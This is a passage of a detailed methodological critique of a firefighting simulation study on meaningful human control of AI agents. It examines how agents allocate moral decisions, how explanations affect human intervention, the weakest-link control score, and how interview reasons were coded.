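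In the experiment, the less autonomous agent allocated 70.62 per cent of decisions to the participant and the more autonomous agent 18.58 per cent. The agents otherwise followed the same rules, including those for searching the building and putting out fires.

The value of 4.2 is an average level of comfort, so it doesn't show that a decision at 4.3 needs a human. Some respondents may have been happy for the robot to make much more sensitive decisions, and others may have objected to it making even routine ones. The rescue decision, at 4.47, is slightly above the reference value, so the average respondent would be a little uneasy about leaving it to the more autonomous agent.

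### Three explanations for an allocation

Both agents gave each participant the same kind of explanation. All the explanations included the situation, the options, the predicted moral sensitivity and the resulting allocation. One group received no additional information.

A second group also saw *feature contributions*, a chart of how much each fact had raised or lowered the prediction. Verhagen and colleagues computed these with SHAP, which starts from a baseline prediction and divides the difference between the baseline and the actual prediction among the facts. For example, if the baseline for the rescue decision were 3.50, the remaining time might add 0.50, the temperature 0.40 and the distance 0.07, giving a prediction of 4.47.

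The third group saw *potential consequences*, a chart of the possible good and bad outcomes of each option. For the rescue decision, it would show what might happen if firefighters went in and if they stayed out. Verhagen and colleagues wrote the outcomes by hand before the experiment and made the charts look as similar as possible to the feature contribution charts.

The chart of feature contributions helps someone understand why the agent classifies a decision as sensitive. The chart of potential consequences shows what is at stake, but the agents did not use these lists of consequences when they allocated decisions. A participant could read about the danger to the firefighters and decide to step in without learning anything about how the agent worked. In this respect, potential consequences resemble the survival statistics that the health professionals valued so much in the hospital.

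Verhagen and colleagues preregistered eight predictions. They expected people to prefer the less autonomous agent, partly because the health professionals had not felt that supervising the agent that made the decisions was teamwork. They also expected explanations of potential consequences to make people more aware of their moral responsibility and more critical of the more autonomous agent. They thought people given the other explanations might trust that agent too much.

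### What happened to the eight predictions

The table compares the predictions with the results. "Behaviour" refers to how often participants left the agent's allocations unchanged, and "ratings" to what they said about those allocations afterwards.

| Prediction | Result | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| More trust in the abilities of the less autonomous agent | F = 0.89, p = 0.34 | No |
| Less trust in the abilities of the more autonomous agent with potential consequences than with the other explanations | Explanation: F = 1.39, p = 0.25; interaction with autonomy: p = 0.98 | No |
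| More moral trust in the less autonomous agent | F = 9.32, p < 0.005 | Yes |
| Moral trust in the more autonomous agent highest with no additional information, then feature contributions, then potential consequences | Explanation: F = 1.36, p = 0.26; interaction with autonomy: p = 0.92 | No |
| With potential consequences, less agreement with the more autonomous agent than with the less autonomous one | Less agreement with the more autonomous agent overall. Behaviour: F = 28.63, p < 0.0001; ratings: F = 7.64, p < 0.01 | Partly |
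| Less agreement with the more autonomous agent when it gives potential consequences | Less agreement with potential consequences across both agents in behaviour (F = 3.81, p < 0.05), no detected effect in ratings (F = 0.23) | Partly |
| Higher control score with the less autonomous agent | F = 4.98, p < 0.05 | Yes |
| Higher control score with potential consequences | F = 1.76, p = 0.17 | No |

The order of the agents is unlikely to explain these results. Verhagen and colleagues varied the order of the agents and of the two buildings, as well as the agents' names. None of these made a significant difference to trust, agreement or control scores.

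### Trust in the agents

Participants rated the agents from 0 to 7 on words such as "capable" and "skilled", which measured trust in their abilities, and "ethical" and "sincere", which measured moral trust. Trust in ability averaged 5.92 for the less autonomous agent and 5.65 for the more autonomous one, a difference that was not significant. Verhagen and colleagues suggest that people judged the agents' abilities by their behaviour, which consistently followed the guidelines. That makes sense, because both agents searched and fought fires in exactly the same way.

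Moral trust averaged 5.81 for the less autonomous agent and 5.44 for the more autonomous one. Participants apparently saw the agent that left more sensitive decisions to them as somewhat more ethical, although barely half reported noticing any difference between the agents. Participants still trusted both agents a great deal. None of the explanations detectably changed either kind of trust.

### Agreement and overruling

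After each task, participants rated whether they agreed with most of the agent's allocations and felt comfortable with them. They rated the less autonomous agent higher on both and overruled it less often. These results suggest that participants preferred more involvement, though they may have overruled the agent less often for another reason.

Suppose participants take back one in five of the decisions that an agent keeps, whatever the decision is about, and never return a decision to the agent. The less autonomous agent keeps about 29 per cent of decisions, so they leave 94 per cent of its allocations unchanged. The more autonomous agent keeps about 81 per cent, so they leave only 84 per cent unchanged. Agreement falls by ten percentage points even though participants treat both agents the same. The ratings do not have this problem, so they are better evidence that people preferred the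 less autonomous agent's allocations.

Participants shown potential consequences overruled the agents more often than those shown feature contributions or given no additional information. Verhagen and colleagues then sorted the responses into accepting an allocation, taking a decision back and returning a decision to the agent. Participants shown potential consequences took decisions back more often than one would expect if explanations made no difference, and those given no additional information did so less often than expected.

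The association was highly significant (χ²(4) = 27.90, p < 0.0001) but weak (Cramér's V = 0.086). The χ² and V values imply about 1,900 allocations, or 26 per participant. The test treats these as independent, although a participant who likes to take charge will do so repeatedly. The p-value therefore exaggerates how certain the result is. The analysis of each participant's agreement rate avoids this problem and still showed an effect of explanation (p < 0.05).

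Verhagen and colleagues also say that showing participants the potential consequences made the most difference when moral sensitivity was high. With the more autonomous agent, participants who saw the consequences took back a growing share of decisions once sensitivity exceeded 4.1, while the share stayed roughly the same in the other two groups. With the less autonomous agent, the differences between explanations were modest.

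This pattern is desirable because it means that people step in where it matters most. But the evidence for it is a graph, and Verhagen and colleagues report no statistical test of whether the effect of the explanation grew with sensitivity. The graph divides the decisions into narrow ranges of sensitivity, with an average of 25 observations in each. The smallest has only 12, so a single decision changes its percentage by eight points. The pattern is plausible, but it would take another experiment to confirm it.

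### More intervention without a higher control score

Control scores averaged 50.58 per cent with the less autonomous agent and 46.90 per cent with the more autonomous one. The 3.68-point difference is small compared with the variation between participants (standard deviations of 10.46 and 11.97 points). Potential consequences changed what participants did, but Verhagen and colleagues detected no effect of explanation on the control score.

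Part of the reason may be how they compute the control score. It is the lowest of five measures: how people coped, what they knew about the situation, what they knew about the agent, how they responded to allocations, and how they judged responsibility. Suppose a participant scores 45 per cent on questions about the agent, her lowest measure, and responds correctly to 60 per cent of its allocations. If potential consequences help her respond correctly to 80 per cent, her control score is still 45 per cent.

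Some of the additional interventions may also have counted against participants. Under the researchers' rule, people working with the more autonomous agent should take back decisions with a sensitivity of 4.2 or more and leave the rest to the agent. Participants who faced potential consequences took back more decisions in most ranges of sensitivity, including some low ones. A person who took back every decision would correct the agent's most questionable allocations but lose credit for the others.

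The experiment was also less likely to detect an effect of explanation than an effect of autonomy. Every participant worked with both agents, so Verhagen and colleagues could compare each person's responses to the two. But each participant saw only one kind of explanation, so the effect of explanation had to be measured between three groups, with about 24 people in each if the groups were equal. A p-value of 0.17 is compatible with either no effect or a modest one.

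It is hard to tell whether overruling an agent shows control. Verhagen and colleagues describe the agreement rate as "an objective and behaviorally grounded measure of meaningful human control" because it captures whether people step in or passively comply. By that measure, potential consequences did increase control. But participants also overruled the more autonomous agent more often, which by the same reasoning means they had more control over it, while the control score indicates they had less.

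The contradiction arises because people can leave an allocation alone for different reasons. A participant who accepts everything may not be paying attention, or the agent may be allocating decisions just as she wants. Frequent overruling shows that a person is able and willing to use her control, but it can also be a sign that the agent tracks her reasons badly. Telling these cases apart requires some judgement of whether each intervention was a good one, in addition to the agreement rate.

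### What participants said about control and responsibility

Verhagen and colleagues did not ask participants directly how much control they had. The closest measure was a questionnaire based on the one from the hospital interviews, with statements about overview, time pressure and discomfort. They included the answers in the control score but did not report the average answers for each agent. The higher score with the less autonomous agent therefore doesn't show that people felt more in control of it.

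When agents explained potential consequences, people took on more decisions, and some of those interviewed mentioned responsibility as a reason. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people "take on greater moral responsibility" when given such explanations. This conclusion also calls for caution, since someone can take a decision back because she feels responsible for it or because she thinks the agent will get it wrong. Participants did rate how morally responsible they and the agent were for bad outcomes, but these ratings, too, went into the control score without separate averages for each explanation.

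Verhagen's (2026) dissertation *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, which includes the experiment, makes the stronger claim that these explanations "are required for responsible human-agent teaming". The experiment does not support that. It shows that explaining potential consequences made people somewhat more likely to intervene, which is a good reason to try such explanations in other settings, but it does not show that people who weren't given them acted irresponsibly.

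### Sensitive decisions left to the agent

The more autonomous agent kept many decisions with a sensitivity of 4.2 or higher. Under the researchers' rule, participants should have taken these back, but on average they did so in only 26.99 per cent of cases. The standard deviation was 29.70 points, so some participants must have taken back few or none of these decisions and others a large share.

Verhagen and colleagues think this low figure suggests that participants "struggled to act upon their assumed responsibility". That is possible, especially since participants were under time pressure and had many messages to read. But they may also have decided to trust the agent with the decision after watching it follow the guidelines. Nothing in the experiment shows that they shared the discomfort that the survey respondents reported on average. For the woman in the earlier example, with a predicted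 sensitivity of 4.47, leaving the decision to a competent agent doesn't seem obviously wrong.

Nothing in the rescue results suggests that the missed interventions did harm. Participants saved between 82 and 100 per cent of the victims, and most saved everyone. Verhagen and colleagues detected no difference in the share saved between the agents or between the explanations. They had designed the tasks to be challenging but achievable, so better decisions could not have saved many more people.

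The figure of 26.99 per cent is still important for designers, because it shows how much depends on who gets a decision by default. The less autonomous agent would have handed every decision in this range to the participant automatically. With the more autonomous agent, the participant had to notice the allocation, object to it and press a button, and usually did not. If a designer wants a human to make a certain kind of decision, assigning it to the human is probably more reliable than leaving it with the agent and hoping the human will intervene.

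Verhagen and colleagues also recommend more human involvement, but they don't think more is always better. The less autonomous agent requires more attention from people, and they suspect that people would not like an agent that handed over nearly everything. Earlier research found that people preferred to let an agent allocate tasks rather than share the allocation or do it themselves, although those tasks did not involve moral decisions. The experiment tested only two thresholds, so it cannot show where additional involvement would start to do more harm than good.

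### How far the results apply to real fires

Verhagen and colleagues recruited the 72 participants from their university and personal contacts. Of these, 68 were between 18 and 34 years old, and at least 67 had a university degree. Training and experience could make professional firefighters quicker to overrule an agent, or more willing to leave it alone when it follows a familiar procedure.

Verhagen and colleagues reply that the sample was well balanced by gender and varied in traits that matter for moral decisions and teamwork, such as willingness to take risks and trust in technology. The variation was not very large; on the nine-point scale for risk-taking, the middle half of participants fell within one point of each other. They also balanced these traits across the three explanation groups, which makes the comparison between explanations fairer but doesn't make the participants more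 like firefighters.

They also defend testing people face to face, which made a larger and more diverse sample impractical. They argue that this kept participants more engaged than an online study would have, and that the task's time pressure and high stakes occur in many other fields. But only the time pressure was real. A participant who sends firefighters into a dangerous room in a game, knowing they will turn back, has less reason to hesitate than a commander at an actual fire.

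A further limitation is that the agents followed fixed rules, behaved consistently and generally kept to firefighting guidelines. Verhagen and colleagues say that this simplification made the agents easy to interpret while keeping them complex enough for the task, and that other researchers could use the same survey method to model moral sensitivity elsewhere. This is a fair defence of comparing the two thresholds. But meaningful control matters most when an agent does something it should not, and participants had few chances to find out whether they would notice.

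Verhagen and colleagues admit that there is no objective point at which a human should take over. They defend their reference value of 4.2 on the grounds that it comes from human judgements and that participants with potential consequences started to take back more decisions at about the same level. They add that a different value would probably change little, because they used it only to calculate how often people responded correctly. But that frequency is one of the five measures in the control score, and the value also determines which decisions count towards the 26.99 per cent. Repeating the calculations with reference values of 4.0 and 4.5 would be easy and would show whether the results change.

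In his dissertation, Verhagen argues that interactive simulations are more realistic than the written scenarios and videos that many researchers use. Another of his studies gives this some support. He compared remote control of a firefighting robot with a system in which the robot suggests where to go and then drives there itself. Four people tried both and appreciated the new system, but 26 people who only watched videos rated it worse than remote control for workload, awareness of the situation and ease of use. A firefighting expert who watched the same videos agreed with the four users. The samples are very small, but the results suggest that laypeople who only watch a robot may judge it differently from people who work with it.

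Verhagen still wants to repeat such tests with professionals in realistic conditions, and suggests the training grounds of the Rotterdam fire brigade. He also calls for longer studies, because 10 to 15 minutes with an agent is too short to see how trust develops. Such studies could address the problem with the agreement rate if experienced firefighters judged each intervention without knowing which explanation the participant had seen. Researchers could then find out whether seeing potential consequences leads people to take back the right decisions or just more decisions.

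## Which measures set the control score in the firefighting study

In the firefighting experiment, each participant's control score depended only on the lowest of five measures. This limiting measure was most often agent understanding, a quiz about what the agent had found and how it allocated decisions. That is weak evidence that understanding the agent matters most for control, because the quiz may have been harder to do well on than the other measures. Using only the lowest measure could also have hidden an effect of the agents' explanations.

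### The five measures

Verhagen and colleagues converted all five measures to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | How they calculated it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operational control | Average agreement with seven statements, from 1 to 5 | "I experienced time pressure during decision making." |
| Involvement | Share of correct answers about the fire and the guidelines | How many victims has the team rescued so far? |
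| Agent understanding | Share of correct answers about the agent | In which office did the agent find a mildly injured man? |
| Agent interaction | Share of allocations to which the participant responded correctly | Taking back a decision with a predicted sensitivity of 4.5 |
| Understanding of moral responsibility | Average of two ratings, from 1 to 7 | How morally responsible are you for bad outcomes? |

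Participants took two quizzes during each task, one about the situation and one about the agent. The task paused after five and ten minutes, and at each pause participants answered four questions from each quiz, for a total of eight questions per quiz in each task.

Some of the questions used to measure "involvement" test knowledge of firefighting guidelines as well as attention. One asked participants to choose what to do about three mildly injured victims in a burning office when smoke was spreading fast and nobody had located the source of the fire. The guidelines favour evacuating first. A participant who watched the screen closely but had forgotten that guideline would lose a point.

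The statements about operational control come from the questionnaire that van der Waa and colleagues wrote for their hospital interviews. Five of the seven statements describe difficulties, so agreeing with them should lower the score. Verhagen and colleagues do not mention reversing these answers, but they probably reversed them, since they attribute low operational control to the demands of the task. Without the reversal, a participant who reported no difficulties, felt fully responsible and was happy with the outcomes would score only 0.29.

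Even with the answers reversed, some statements are a poor guide to control. Participants lose points on operational control for feeling uncomfortable about some decisions, and for making decisions they would not want to make in real life. But people naturally feel uncomfortable when deciding whether firefighters should risk their lives, and a participant who felt nothing may have understood less of what was at stake. In the second hospital study, statements like these belong to a separate measure, moral load.

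The scoring of moral responsibility is less clear. Participants rated how morally responsible they and the agent each were for bad outcomes. The appendix lists both questions with the same scale, from "not responsible at all" to "very responsible", and Verhagen and colleagues state only that they averaged the ratings. If they did not reverse the rating of the agent first, a participant who accepts full responsibility and assigns none to the agent would average 4 out of 7, or 0.50 on the common scale, and their control score could not exceed 0.50. A participant who holds both themselves and the agent fully responsible would get 1.00 on this measure.

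That would be backwards, because Verhagen and colleagues want explanations to make people aware of their own responsibility without leading them to hold the agent accountable. Reversing the rating of the agent would give her 1.00 and him 0.50. For operational control, their interpretation of the results suggests they reversed the answers, but nothing similar indicates whether they did so for responsibility.

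### Where the rule came from

The practice of taking the lowest measure comes from research on automated driving. Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019), in *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*, divided such systems into components of the vehicle and the driver, so that engineers and licensing authorities could trace who controls them. Their "cascade" rates four aspects of the tracing condition on a six-point scale:

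- whether someone exerts operational control
- whether a human is involved
- whether that person can understand and interact with the system
- whether they can understand their moral responsibility for it

The rating for each aspect cannot exceed the rating for the one before it, so a low rating limits the final score. For example, if an inattentive driver struggles to take back control of an automated car, her sense of moral responsibility cannot raise the final score, even if it is excellent.

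The driving version can include several people, such as a driver and a designer, and uses the highest rating for each aspect, so a designer's knowledge can make up for a driver's ignorance. The firefighting score covers only the participant, which makes it narrower than the tracing condition, which a designer can also meet.

In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) adapted the cascade after an online focus group with five experts. The experts had backgrounds in computer science, engineering, law and human factors, and all had published on meaningful human control, but none took part as a firefighter. For about 90 minutes, they discussed six deliberately provocative statements, including the claim that only subjective measures can capture tracing.

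Most of the experts considered the cascade valuable, though imperfect, and none knew of a better way to quantify tracing. One proposed an objective test of understanding, in which researchers ask operators what the robot will do in a particular situation and then let it act. Verhagen and colleagues then recommended quizzes for both involvement and understanding. In the experiment, however, the only questions about the agent that required a prediction were about what it would do next.

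The experts also warned against relying on the final score, and all agreed that researchers should examine the individual scores because combining them removes information. Verhagen and colleagues illustrate this with two operators. The first has cascade scores of 3, 3, 0, 0 and a final score of 0, and the second has cascade scores of 3, 3, 2, 2 and a final score of 2. The first is overloaded and may lack only the ability to interact with the robot. The second is inexperienced and may also have a poor understanding of the robot and of her responsibility, so the first may be easier to help despite the lower final score.

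In his dissertation, Verhagen describes the firefighting experiment as an application of this evaluation method, but the experiment simplified it. The 2024 proposal was to assess people's understanding of moral responsibility in an interview and to check whether outcomes followed ethical guidelines. The experiment used the two ratings instead. Verhagen and colleagues report how often each measure was the lowest but not its average score, so readers cannot tell whether participants did badly on a measure or only slightly worse than on the others.

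### How an improvement can disappear

Suppose a participant has these results:

- operational control: 0.60
- involvement: 0.75
- agent understanding: 0.50
- agent interaction: 0.80
- understanding of moral responsibility: 0.70

Her control score is 0.50, set by agent understanding, which is the lowest of the five measures. Agent interaction and her understanding of moral responsibility are both higher, and the lower of operational control and involvement is 0.60.

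Even if her agent interaction rises to 0.90, her control score stays at 0.50. To raise the score, she would have to answer another question about the agent correctly, perhaps the one about where it found an injured man.

The score can reflect the harms of an explanation but not its benefits. For example, a participant might score 0.60 on agent interaction and 0.55 on operational control, his lowest measure, which sets his control score. An explanation prompts him to take back more of the right decisions, which raises his agent interaction to 0.80, but the extra work puts him under pressure and lowers his operational control to 0.50. His control score therefore falls from 0.55 to 0.50, despite the larger gain in agent interaction.

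The quizzes were also poorly suited to detecting what participants learned from the explanations. No question about the agent required the chart of feature contributions. When participants had to choose the condition under which the agent allocated a decision to itself or to them, the intended answer was evidently always that the predicted sensitivity was below or above the threshold, and every group saw that prediction.

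The chart might even have lowered a participant's involvement score by a point. Participants had to pick a fact that determines whether to extinguish the fire or evacuate first, and the options included the number of victims and the speed of the smoke. The correct answer was presumably the speed of the smoke, since the guideline mentions smoke. But the number of victims raises the predicted sensitivity of this decision, so a participant who had studied the chart could reasonably have chosen it.

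The lack of a detected effect of explanations on the control score is therefore weak evidence that explanations made no difference to control. Comparing each of the five measures separately across the three groups would be a better test.

### How often each measure was the lowest

Verhagen and colleagues report the following percentages for both agents and all explanations together. The numbers of cases are inferred from the percentages.

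| Limiting measure | Share of cases | Inferred number |
|---|---|---|
| Agent understanding | 39.46% | 58 |
| Involvement | 19.05% | 28 |
| Operational control | 19.05% | 28 |
| Understanding of moral responsibility | 12.24% | 18 |
| Agent interaction | 10.20% | 15 |

These numbers add up to 147, but 72 participants working with two agents produce only 144 control scores. The three extra cases are probably ties, in which two measures were equally low and both counted. Three ties would be surprisingly few, since each quiz has only nine possible scores and the two scores should often match. Verhagen and colleagues may have counted only one of the measures in some ties.

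They break the figures down by agent and by explanation for only two measures. The numbers in brackets are again inferred.

| Condition | Operational control was lowest | Agent interaction was lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Less autonomous agent | 26.03% (19 of 73) | 1.37% (1 of 73) |
| More autonomous agent | 12.16% (9 of 74) | 18.92% (14 of 74) |
| No additional information | 16.33% (8 of 49) | 16.33% (8 of 49) |
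| Feature contributions | 16.67% (8 of 48) | 10.42% (5 of 48) |
| Potential consequences | 24.00% (12 of 50) | 4.00% (2 of 50) |

Verhagen and colleagues think operational control was more often the lowest measure when the agent explained potential consequences because taking back decisions is demanding. This is plausible, but the difference from each of the other groups is only four cases. They also doubt that more training could improve people's interaction with agents that give the other explanations. The relevant counts are eight, five and two cases, and they report no statistical test of the differences. The pattern is a reason to look at the measures themselves, but it cannot support a conclusion about what training can achieve.

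Operational control was the lowest measure more often with the less autonomous agent. Verhagen and colleagues attribute this to the heavier demands of that agent, which hands over more decisions. But the difference also partly reflects how often agent interaction set the score. It did so much more often with the more autonomous agent, and when it does, operational control usually cannot. Without those cases, operational control was lowest in 19 of 72 cases with the less autonomous agent and 9 of 60 with the more autonomous one, which reduces the gap from about 14 percentage points to 11. Their explanation may still be right, but average operational control would be much better evidence for it than how often that measure was lowest.

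### Why agent understanding was lowest most often

Verhagen and colleagues call agent understanding the most frequent cause of the scores, but they do not conclude that poor understanding was the main obstacle to control. When they discuss what needs improving, they concentrate on operational control for the less autonomous agent and interaction for the more autonomous one.

The quiz questions are a good reason for caution. For each agent, the appendix lists four questions about which victim it found in which office, two about when it allocates decisions, and one about its next action. Each task had eight questions, so participants presumably answered the one about the next action at both pauses. If so, half the quiz tested memory of victims and offices.

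Such questions have some value because a supervisor who does not know what the agent has been doing is unlikely to notice a mistake. Research on awareness also usually treats perceiving events as the basis for understanding and predicting them. But a participant does not need to remember where the agent found a mildly injured man, who may already be safe, to judge whether the agent should make the next decision about sending in firefighters.

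The questions about allocation are more relevant, but their correct answers are the same for both agents. A participant could answer them all correctly without noticing that one agent left her far more decisions than the other did, and barely half of the participants noticed this. Knowing how many decisions an agent makes itself seems essential for supervising it, but the control score does not include this knowledge.

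Participants could also lose points for describing the agent's behaviour correctly. One question asked when the agent keeps for itself the decision whether to extinguish or evacuate first, and one of the possible answers was "if fire source is located". Under the agents' formula, both agents always keep this decision once someone has located the source, as long as there are no more than four victims. A participant who had worked this out by watching the agent and chose that answer would probably have been marked wrong.

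The quizzes have so few questions that one answer changes the result by 12.5 points, while the average control scores for the two agents differed by only 3.68. Someone who guesses on every quiz question will average 25 per cent, but someone who chooses the middle of every rating scale gets 50 per cent, so a low quiz score does not mean the same thing as a low questionnaire score.

Taking the lowest measure makes the effect of luck worse, because it picks whichever result happened to turn out badly. Suppose a participant has a 60 per cent chance of answering any question correctly, and her results on the two quizzes are independent. She will average 60 per cent on each quiz, but the lower of her two results will average only about 50 per cent. Adding three more measures can only reduce the final score.

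This also makes the level of the scores hard to interpret. The average scores were close to 50 per cent, which Verhagen and colleagues describe as moderate control with room for improvement. But these averages depend on how difficult the questions were and how many measures the score includes. With easier questions in place of the four about victims and offices, agent understanding would have limited fewer scores and the average control score would probably have risen, even though no one would have had more control over the agent.

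### A rule that rewards doing nothing

The measure of agent interaction has a different problem, which affects the comparison between the agents. With the less autonomous agent, participants lose credit only for changing an allocation, either by taking back a decision with a sensitivity below 3.6 or by returning one above 3.5 to the agent. A participant who never changes an allocation therefore gets a perfect score.

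Participants can also lose credit for failing to act, but only with the more autonomous agent. They should take back any decision with a sensitivity from 4.2 to 5.0, so they lose credit whenever they leave such a decision to the agent. This helps explain why the interaction measure determined 14 scores with the more autonomous agent and only one with the less autonomous agent.

The more autonomous agent keeps a decision with a predicted sensitivity of 3.8, while the less autonomous agent hands it to the human. Participants lose credit for reversing either choice, by taking the decision back from the first or returning it to the second. The measure therefore treats the same decision as the agent's in one case and the human's in the other, although the researchers' reference value is 4.2 in both. For decisions between 3.5 and 4.2, participants gain credit for accepting whatever the agent has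 chosen.

This rule may explain part of the difference in control scores. The gap of 3.68 points amounts to about 265 points across 72 participants. Interaction would account for the entire gap if it had lowered the 14 scores with the more autonomous agent to an average of 19 points below those participants' next-lowest measures. The actual reduction may have been smaller, in which case interaction explains only part of the gap. Recalculating the scores without agent interaction would show how much it explains.

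Counting missed interventions is defensible because the difference in control could be real. People must watch an agent more closely when it keeps sensitive decisions for itself, and they have less control if they don't. But this defence depends on whether those decisions needed a human, which the reference value of 4.2 does not establish.

The measure also counts missed and unnecessary interventions as equally bad. Suppose the more autonomous agent hands over two decisions with sensitivities above 5.0 and keeps eight, three with sensitivities between 4.2 and 5.0 and five below 4.2. Anna accepts the two decisions she receives and takes back the three sensitive ones, along with three of the five below 4.2. Ben accepts every allocation. Each responds correctly to seven of the ten allocations and scores 0.70, even though Anna took back all three decisions that should be taken back under the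 rule and Ben took back none.

Two of the experts in the focus group told Verhagen and colleagues that making an unnecessary intervention matters little for meaningful control, but missing a necessary one matters a great deal. They would therefore have ranked Anna far above Ben. The hit rate, which is the share of necessary interventions that a person makes, fits this view. Anna's hit rate is 100 per cent and Ben's is zero.

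A participant could also get a perfect hit rate by taking back every decision. This would defeat the purpose of having an agent, and in a real fire it could leave the operator too busy to notice an emergency. Verhagen and colleagues' 2024 proposal also included the share of a person's interventions that were necessary, which is 50 per cent for Anna. Reporting both figures would show that Anna intervenes too often and that Ben doesn't intervene at all.

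The experts added that the reason for a missed intervention matters. They all took a miss caused by overload as a sign that meaningful control was lacking, because the system required more of the operator than was reasonable. If the operator could not have known that a decision was sensitive, some thought the designer might be responsible. None of these reasons can be identified from the logged behaviour.

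### Taking the lowest measure or the average

Despite these problems, there is a good argument for a weakest-link rule. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present tracking and tracing as necessary conditions, so strength in one does not make up for the absence of the other. A supervisor who understands an agent perfectly but cannot stop it lacks an important kind of control, however attentive and responsible she is. The health professionals who worked with the deciding agent in the hospital made much the same complaint.

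The table applies both rules to the participant whose measures were 0.60, 0.75, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.70.

| Case | Lowest measure | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Original results | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Agent interaction rises from 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| One more correct answer about the agent | 0.60 | 0.695 |
| Agent interaction falls to 0 | 0 | 0.51 |

The average reflects her better responses to the agent's allocations, while the lowest measure does not. The average also depends much less on a single quiz question. Remembering one more victim raises it by only 2.5 points but raises the lowest measure by ten. But the average still gives her 0.51 when she responds wrongly to every allocation, which is about the same as participants' control scores in the study. That would falsely reassure a regulator who wants to know whether anyone can stop an agent from doing harm.

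Neither rule is right for all five measures. The weakest-link rule is justified only if each measure captures something necessary for control. Being able to intervene is plausibly necessary in this task, so a score of zero there should count heavily. It is doubtful that the operational control and agent understanding measures capture something necessary, because feeling uncomfortable about a hard decision or forgetting where the agent found a victim probably doesn't mean that someone lacks control.

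The rule also requires comparable measures, and converting them all to a scale from 0 to 1 does not make them comparable. Researchers could instead compare participants with experienced operators. Suppose trained firefighters typically scored 0.60 on the quiz about the agent and 0.95 on agent interaction. The participant's 0.50 for understanding would then be 83 per cent of the professional level, and her 0.80 for interaction would be 84 per cent. Her understanding looks much weaker than her interaction on the original scale, but she would be about equally good at both relative to professionals. If the firefighters scored only 0.55 on the quiz, interaction would become her limiting measure, even though her own scores were the same.

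## How people's reasons for stepping in were collected and coded

Verhagen and colleagues interviewed 22 of the 72 participants in the firefighting experiment, because neither the control score nor the log of button presses shows why a participant took a decision back. They also asked participants to write down whether they had noticed a difference between the two agents and which one they would choose. Some interviewees had stepped in because they doubted the agent, and others because they thought a human should decide. Among the people who noticed the difference, twice as many preferred the less autonomous agent as the more autonomous one. Both findings depend on how the researchers sorted free answers into categories, a step they describe only briefly.

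### From an answer to a theme

Verhagen and colleagues used reflexive thematic analysis, a method that the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke developed. A researcher who uses it looks for patterns of meaning across people's answers, and treats her own knowledge and judgement as part of the method rather than as a source of error. The article does not go through the steps for the interviews, but Verhagen's dissertation does so for the earlier focus group with five experts on meaningful human control. The method has six phases:

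1. The researcher gets to know the data. For the focus group, this meant correcting an automatic transcript against the video, reading it closely and highlighting interesting passages.
2. She attaches codes, which are short labels for what a passage means. One code from the focus group was "challenges the use of thresholds".
3. She groups the codes into candidate themes, for example by sorting them into lists and then arranging them on a visual map.
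4. She goes back to the data and revises the themes. A theme may turn out to be part of another one, or a sub-theme may deserve to stand alone.
5. She defines the themes and settles their boundaries. The focus group analysis went from ten themes and eight sub-themes to six themes and eleven sub-themes.
6. She writes the report.

The focus group analysis was deductive, so its coding started from existing theory, whereas inductive coding starts from the data. The analysis was also at least partly semantic. Semantic codes stay close to what people said, while latent codes describe ideas they left implicit.

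These choices affect the result. One expert challenged "the very notion of thresholding" as reflecting a desire to quantify everything. Verhagen placed this remark under the theme that the cascade is a valuable tool for quantifying the tracing condition, in a sub-theme about aiming for the highest score instead of a minimum. The remark would have fitted equally well under another theme in the final set, that meaningful human control can be put into practice without numbers. A researcher who used latent codes might have read it as distrust of the whole exercise.

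In a reflexive analysis, a point can become a theme however few people raise it. One of the six main themes, that meaningful human control is a matter of degree, came from a brief discussion in which two experts made the point explicitly. Verhagen notes that a shorter description does not make such a theme less important. This is sensible if the aim is to find out which considerations exist, since one person may raise one that nobody else thought to mention. It also means that counts from a reflexive analysis don't show how common a reason is.

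One person coded the focus group. The dissertation's justification is that the aim was to find nuanced themes rather than consensus between coders. This is convincing for five experts discussing a definition, but less so for the firefighting interviews, where the researchers counted reasons and compared the counts between groups.

### Two coders and a fixed codebook

Researchers who want to count reasons usually write a codebook first. It defines each category and gives examples and rules for borderline cases. Two coders then apply it separately to the same answers, and the researchers calculate how well the coders agree.

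Simple percentages are misleading here because two people who assigned labels at random would also agree some of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders read 20 answers from people who took decisions back, and label each answer as about human responsibility or about the agent's capability.

| | Second coder: responsibility | Second coder: capability |
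|---|---|---|
| First coder: responsibility | 8 | 4 |
| First coder: capability | 2 | 6 |

The two coders agree on 14 of the 20 answers, or 0.70. The first chose "responsibility" for 60 per cent of the answers and the second for 50 per cent. If they had assigned labels at random at these rates, both would have chosen "responsibility" for 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 of the answers and "capability" for 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. Chance agreement is therefore 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. This is fairly low, so the researchers would probably clarify the definitions and have the coders try again.

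The correction for chance agreement matters most when one category is very common. Suppose each coder labels 18 of the 20 answers "responsibility" and two "capability", but they choose different answers for "capability". They agree on 16 answers, or 80 per cent, all of them labelled "responsibility". Chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.82, so kappa is about −0.11, which is slightly worse than chance.

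A high kappa shows that two coders applied the rules in the same way, but the rules may still be bad. For example, if the rule were to code every answer containing "should" as responsibility, the coders would agree almost perfectly, yet both would misread "the agent should have noticed the smoke" as a remark about human responsibility. A reflexive analyst is less likely to make that mistake.

The better method depends on the claim. A researcher can learn a lot about what people mean by "too sensitive for an agent" from one person's careful reading of their answers. To claim that one explanation makes people mention responsibility more often than another does, she needs a coding rule that someone else could apply with the same result. She also has to ask everyone the same question and report how many people she asked in each group. Even then, the count is only an estimate for people like those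 in her sample.

### Why participants took decisions back

The table shows the reasons Verhagen and colleagues report for taking decisions back. A zero means they list no such reason for that group.

| Additional explanation | Task performance and safety | Agent capability and alignment | Human control and responsibility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Feature contributions | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
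| Potential consequences | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

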